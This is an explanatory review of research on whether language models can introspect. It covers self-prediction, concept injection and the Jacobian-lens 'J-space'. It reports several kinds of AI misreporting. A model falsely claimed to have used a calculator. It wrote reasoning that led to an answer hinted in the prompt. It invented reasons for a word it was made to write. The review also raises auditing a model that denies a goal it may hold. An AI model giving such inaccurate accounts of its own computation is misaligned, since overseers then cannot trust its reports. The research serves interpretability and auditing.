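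The model's prior would lead it to describe the school method. Its training text probably contains thousands of explanations of addition, and nearly all of them describe carrying the one. The model learned to explain addition by imitating that text, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights gave right answers. Nothing in training required the two to match. A model that added in some other way would probably write the same explanation, so the explanation isn't evidence of how this model adds, even though it correctly describes how to add.

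Other explanations by the same model were only sometimes accurate. When one problem required the square root of 0.64, the written reasoning matched the traced computation. When another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator and, judging from the graph, seems to have guessed. When the prompt included a proposed answer to that problem, the model chose reasoning steps that led to that answer. All three explanations would look reasonable to someone who saw only the text.

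*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions for calling a self-report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. It must depend on that state through the model's internals, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words. The model's account of carrying the one fails the first condition because it is inaccurate.

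### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

If a model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same evidence can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models about answers they would give. For example, they asked a model for the second character of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", without letting it write the word first. They ran the original prompt separately to see what the model wrote.

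The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's behaviour, then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. The table shows accuracy on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
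|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the ability came mostly from training. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer, and even afterwards GPT-3.5's advantage was less than 1 percentage point.

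The models also learned to forecast the probabilities of their possible answers, even though each training example gave only the most likely answer. For example, if a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should forecast "a" as the second letter with 70% probability. On a test of this kind, training Llama to predict itself cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training for cross-prediction cut it only to 21.3.

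Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The fine-tuning data contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions therefore did not come only from facts about itself that it had memorized earlier.

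Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model might first work out that it would write "Fuji", then pick out the "u". This resembles the elephant riddle, where the model may work out the unstated animal before answering "Africa". Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review, since a model can't work out a long text before writing its first word.

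A model can simulate itself without being able to inspect its own states. It only needs the right weights, so a close copy could do it equally well. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) therefore argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model's advantage at predicting itself may reflect differences between it and the model it is compared with, rather than introspection. According to Lindsey, they found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model's advantage on itself was no larger than expected from this similarity.

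In a hypothetical example, three models agree with a target on 50%, 70% and 90% of ordinary prompts, and predict its behaviour with 35%, 40% and 45% accuracy. Each 20 points of agreement adds 5 points of accuracy, so a model that always agreed with the target should reach 47.5%. If the target predicts itself with 48% accuracy, privileged access is needed to explain only the remaining 0.5 points. Binder and colleagues compared models from different companies, which can't separate the effect of privileged access from that of similarity to the target.

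They acknowledge that their tasks also have little practical use, because anyone who wants to know what a model would write can run it. A warning that outside pressure would sway the model's answer would be more useful. Llama learned to predict whether it would give in to a user's pressure with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. As in the hint tests of natural language autoencoders, the model showed no privileged information about itself where an auditor would most want it.

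### Training models to explain their answers

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested explanations more directly, using established interpretability methods to supply the right answers. The researchers fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of examples covering what a feature represents, what patching an activation does, and which parts of the input affect an answer. Models generally explained their own computations better than other models did, though a shared vector format may account for part of the advantage on features and activations. Explaining which parts of the input affect an answer is closer to the addition example than the other two tasks are.

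Lindsey also describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly generated weights for their attributes. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its choices. Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed them from general knowledge. But it could have inferred them from the training examples, and another model given the same examples might have done so too.

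Even a true report can come from something other than the process it seems to describe. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Haiku 3.5 has features that lead it to decline questions by default, and others that switch these off when a name is familiar. The model declined to name a paper by a little-known researcher, but when asked about the well-known Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper he did not write. The model apparently used the familiarity of the name to judge whether it could answer.

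### Adding a concept and asking about it

Nobody knows in advance what a model's ordinary states contain, so Lindsey put known content into them and asked the model about it. The method, called concept injection, starts with a list of 50 words. For each word, such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

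In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey steered the model with the vector at one layer from just before this question until the end of the reply.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept.

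Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the best strength. At other settings it did worse. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, because

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so a general habit of claiming to notice things can't explain the 20%.

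### Why noticing is stronger evidence than naming

Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to write about it, whatever the question. In Lindsey's example, a model is asked what it is thinking about while someone stimulates its tendency to write "love". It starts with an ordinary opening, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The answer is correct and depends on the model's internal state, but the model could give it without recognizing that state.

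The claim to have noticed something is harder to explain this way. A vector for "bread" pushes the model toward bread, but there is no obvious reason it would also push the model toward "yes". It also matters whether the claim comes before the odd word, because once the model has written that word, it can read it and infer that something is wrong. In one reply that Lindsey quotes, the model denied detecting a thought, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and then wrote that this was odd and that it did detect one, which shows inference from its own text. In another, the model denied any injection and added that the ocean remained calm, which shows a concept affecting the output without the model noticing.

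Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes the model answer "yes" more often. The same vectors did not increase the rate of "yes" on unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it mention the injected concept, such as bread. To test this, Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

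In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write that word. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often claimed that it had meant to write it. Injecting the concept afterwards had no similar effect. The answer therefore depended partly on the model's earlier states, which is better evidence that the model can access its own states than naming a concept correctly. But the model also invented false reasons for having thought of bread.

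### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts and about 88,000 trials with injections. The rates below are shares of coherent replies, averaged over injection strengths.

| Model | Claimed to detect an injection (worst to best layer) | Named the right concept (worst to best layer) |
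|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

When Qwen claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. So its claim to have detected something depended on the injection, but the name usually came from its prior over words. This explanation fits Llama less well. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%, but Llama shows no such preference for it when asked to name a word.

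Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Correct names tended to appear later in a reply than wrong ones, perhaps because the continuing injection took time to overcome the default answer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the user's message, detection barely changed, but the models mentioned the right concept less often if the injection was in the middle or late layers. The researchers compare these results with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people invent explanations after the fact.

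At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself, so the researchers concentrated on layers where this did not happen. Even there, at one layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked whether it had received an injected thought than to any of these other questions, but some of its correct detections may still reflect a readiness to agree with strange suggestions.

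Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in open models. They found late features that promote the answer "no" by default. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to it and suppress the late ones, which lets the model answer "yes". The ability appeared after training on preferences between replies, but not after ordinary fine-tuning on examples. The researchers also present evidence against the simpler explanation that some concept vectors happen to point toward "yes".

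A real detection can therefore be narrow. The default "no" may also hide detections. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to the middle layers in replies where the models denied noticing anything. They found that the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. The late layers then suppressed the "yes".

### How much a detection requires

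Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how hard it is to find an injection. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine short sentences, added a vector to the activations of one, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activation at the last token. OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could test it at many stages.

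| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even random weights carry a trace of the injection forward to later tokens. In the untrained network, the probe's shuffled baseline was 11.3%. A model that finds the altered sentence is reporting something a very simple classifier can also detect, so it need not have any general ability to inspect its computation.

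The injections in this table were also large, four times the length of a typical activation, and were added after the model's first layer. At that depth, a state still mostly reflects the word itself, so an injection may resemble an odd word in the text. When the researchers injected at the seventh layer instead, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. They warn that a low score at one layer does not prove a general inability, but the drop also makes success at a single layer weak evidence of a general ability.

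Training can improve the reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report brief injections and correctly named "volcano", a concept absent from its training. This shows that the skill can be taught, but not that models use it in ordinary work. No injection takes place when Claude Haiku adds two numbers, and a model that reliably detected an injection of "bread" might still describe the method taught in school when asked how it adds.

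### Which states a model can report

Some states may be easier to report than others. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* tested whether models could learn, from labelled examples in the prompt, to report how far their activations lay along a chosen direction. The models did better on directions with a clear meaning and on those that accounted for more of the variation between activations. The paper concludes that models can monitor only a small part of their activations. Lindsey objects that a model might pass this test by detecting what the labelled examples have in common, without monitoring its activations.

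Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model can report, hold in mind on request and reason with a small set of its representations, while most of its processing happens outside that set. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

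They find these representations with the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to a state at layer ℓ would change the final state, at the same token or a later one, and averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ

The matrix *J*ℓ takes the place of all the later layers, and the usual final step turns the result into word probabilities:

softmax(*W* norm(*J*ℓ*h*ℓ))

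The logit lens is the same calculation without *J*ℓ. Suppose a state has two coordinates, (1, 0), and the score for "spider" depends only on the second. The logit lens doesn't pick out "spider". But if raising the first coordinate by 1 at this layer usually raises the second by 2 at the final layer, the Jacobian lens turns (1, 0) into a state whose second coordinate is 2, and "spider" scores highly. Because *J*ℓ is averaged over many texts, the Jacobian lens picks out words that the state tends to lead to, even if the model isn't about to write them in the current text.

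The lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states they can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The part of an activation in the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the activation's variance.

### Testing the workspace claim

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split ordinary concept vectors, made in the same way as Lindsey's, into their J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. The table shows how often a swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers, with all changes scaled to the same size.

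| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Directions from the Jacobian lens | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% |

This result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the words a model writes, including its reports. The reasoning tests are less open to this objection. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the unstated step changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of that step did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

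These experiments also complicate the conclusion that models detect an injection but not its content. Gurnee and colleagues injected single lens directions into the user's message only, so that no injection pushed the model toward the word while it replied. They also wrote the start of the reply, in which the model claims to have detected a thought. Without an injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", much like Qwen's "apple". With one, it named the injected concept in most trials, so the content was available to a later report. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the experiment doesn't test whether the model can notice an injection, only whether it can name the concept.

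The clearest evidence for a boundary comes from an experiment with a Spanish passage. The researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with "French" and asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. Its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage under the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have had another representation of the language, which it used for writing but not for answering questions about it.

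A similar test used text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. Swapping the numbers changed the model's answer but not where it broke lines.

### What a model may be unable to report

The line-length test shows why a correct answer may not describe what the model was doing before it was asked. Asking the question seems to bring the number into the J-space. The answer is then accurate about the text and about the model's state after the question, but the model uses a different representation to break lines. Changing the reported number would therefore not change where the lines break.

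Information outside the J-space would be even harder to detect by asking. The model would still answer, and its prior would produce something plausible, as it did with "apple" and perhaps with carrying the one. A denial is equally weak evidence that a state is absent. In an audit, a model that denies having some goal could be right, lying, or unable to put the relevant state into words.

The J-space may not mark the real limit of what a model can report. *J-Space* (2026), an explanation of the method for general readers, points out that the lens handles concepts poorly if they don't fit into one token, and that its linear approximation is imperfect. A model might therefore still be able to report in a phrase something that the lens misses. A small share of variance also doesn't mean a small share of information. The article's example on an open model, Gemma 3 4B, does support the method's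 basic usefulness. "Spiders" became the top word in the Jacobian lens at layer 22, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

The comparison with a workspace is only approximate. If many processes read the same representation, one swap should change all the answers that depend on it. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent together, but over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Swaps between numbers failed especially often, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles numbers outside the J-space or the lens has the wrong directions for them. They also acknowledge that a language model lacks the recurrent loops and separate processors of the brain's supposed workspace.

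According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see strong evidence that the J-space makes information widely available, but only preliminary signs that models monitor themselves. A model would need to monitor itself to report how it adds. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in order, so intermediate results can enter the J-space. An estimate such as "near 92" might not, because no single word expresses it. Researchers could test this by applying the lens to 36 + 59. They could then alter the estimate and the last digit separately and ask the model again how it got its answer. If the answer changed but the model still described carrying the one, its explanation would not depend on the computation.
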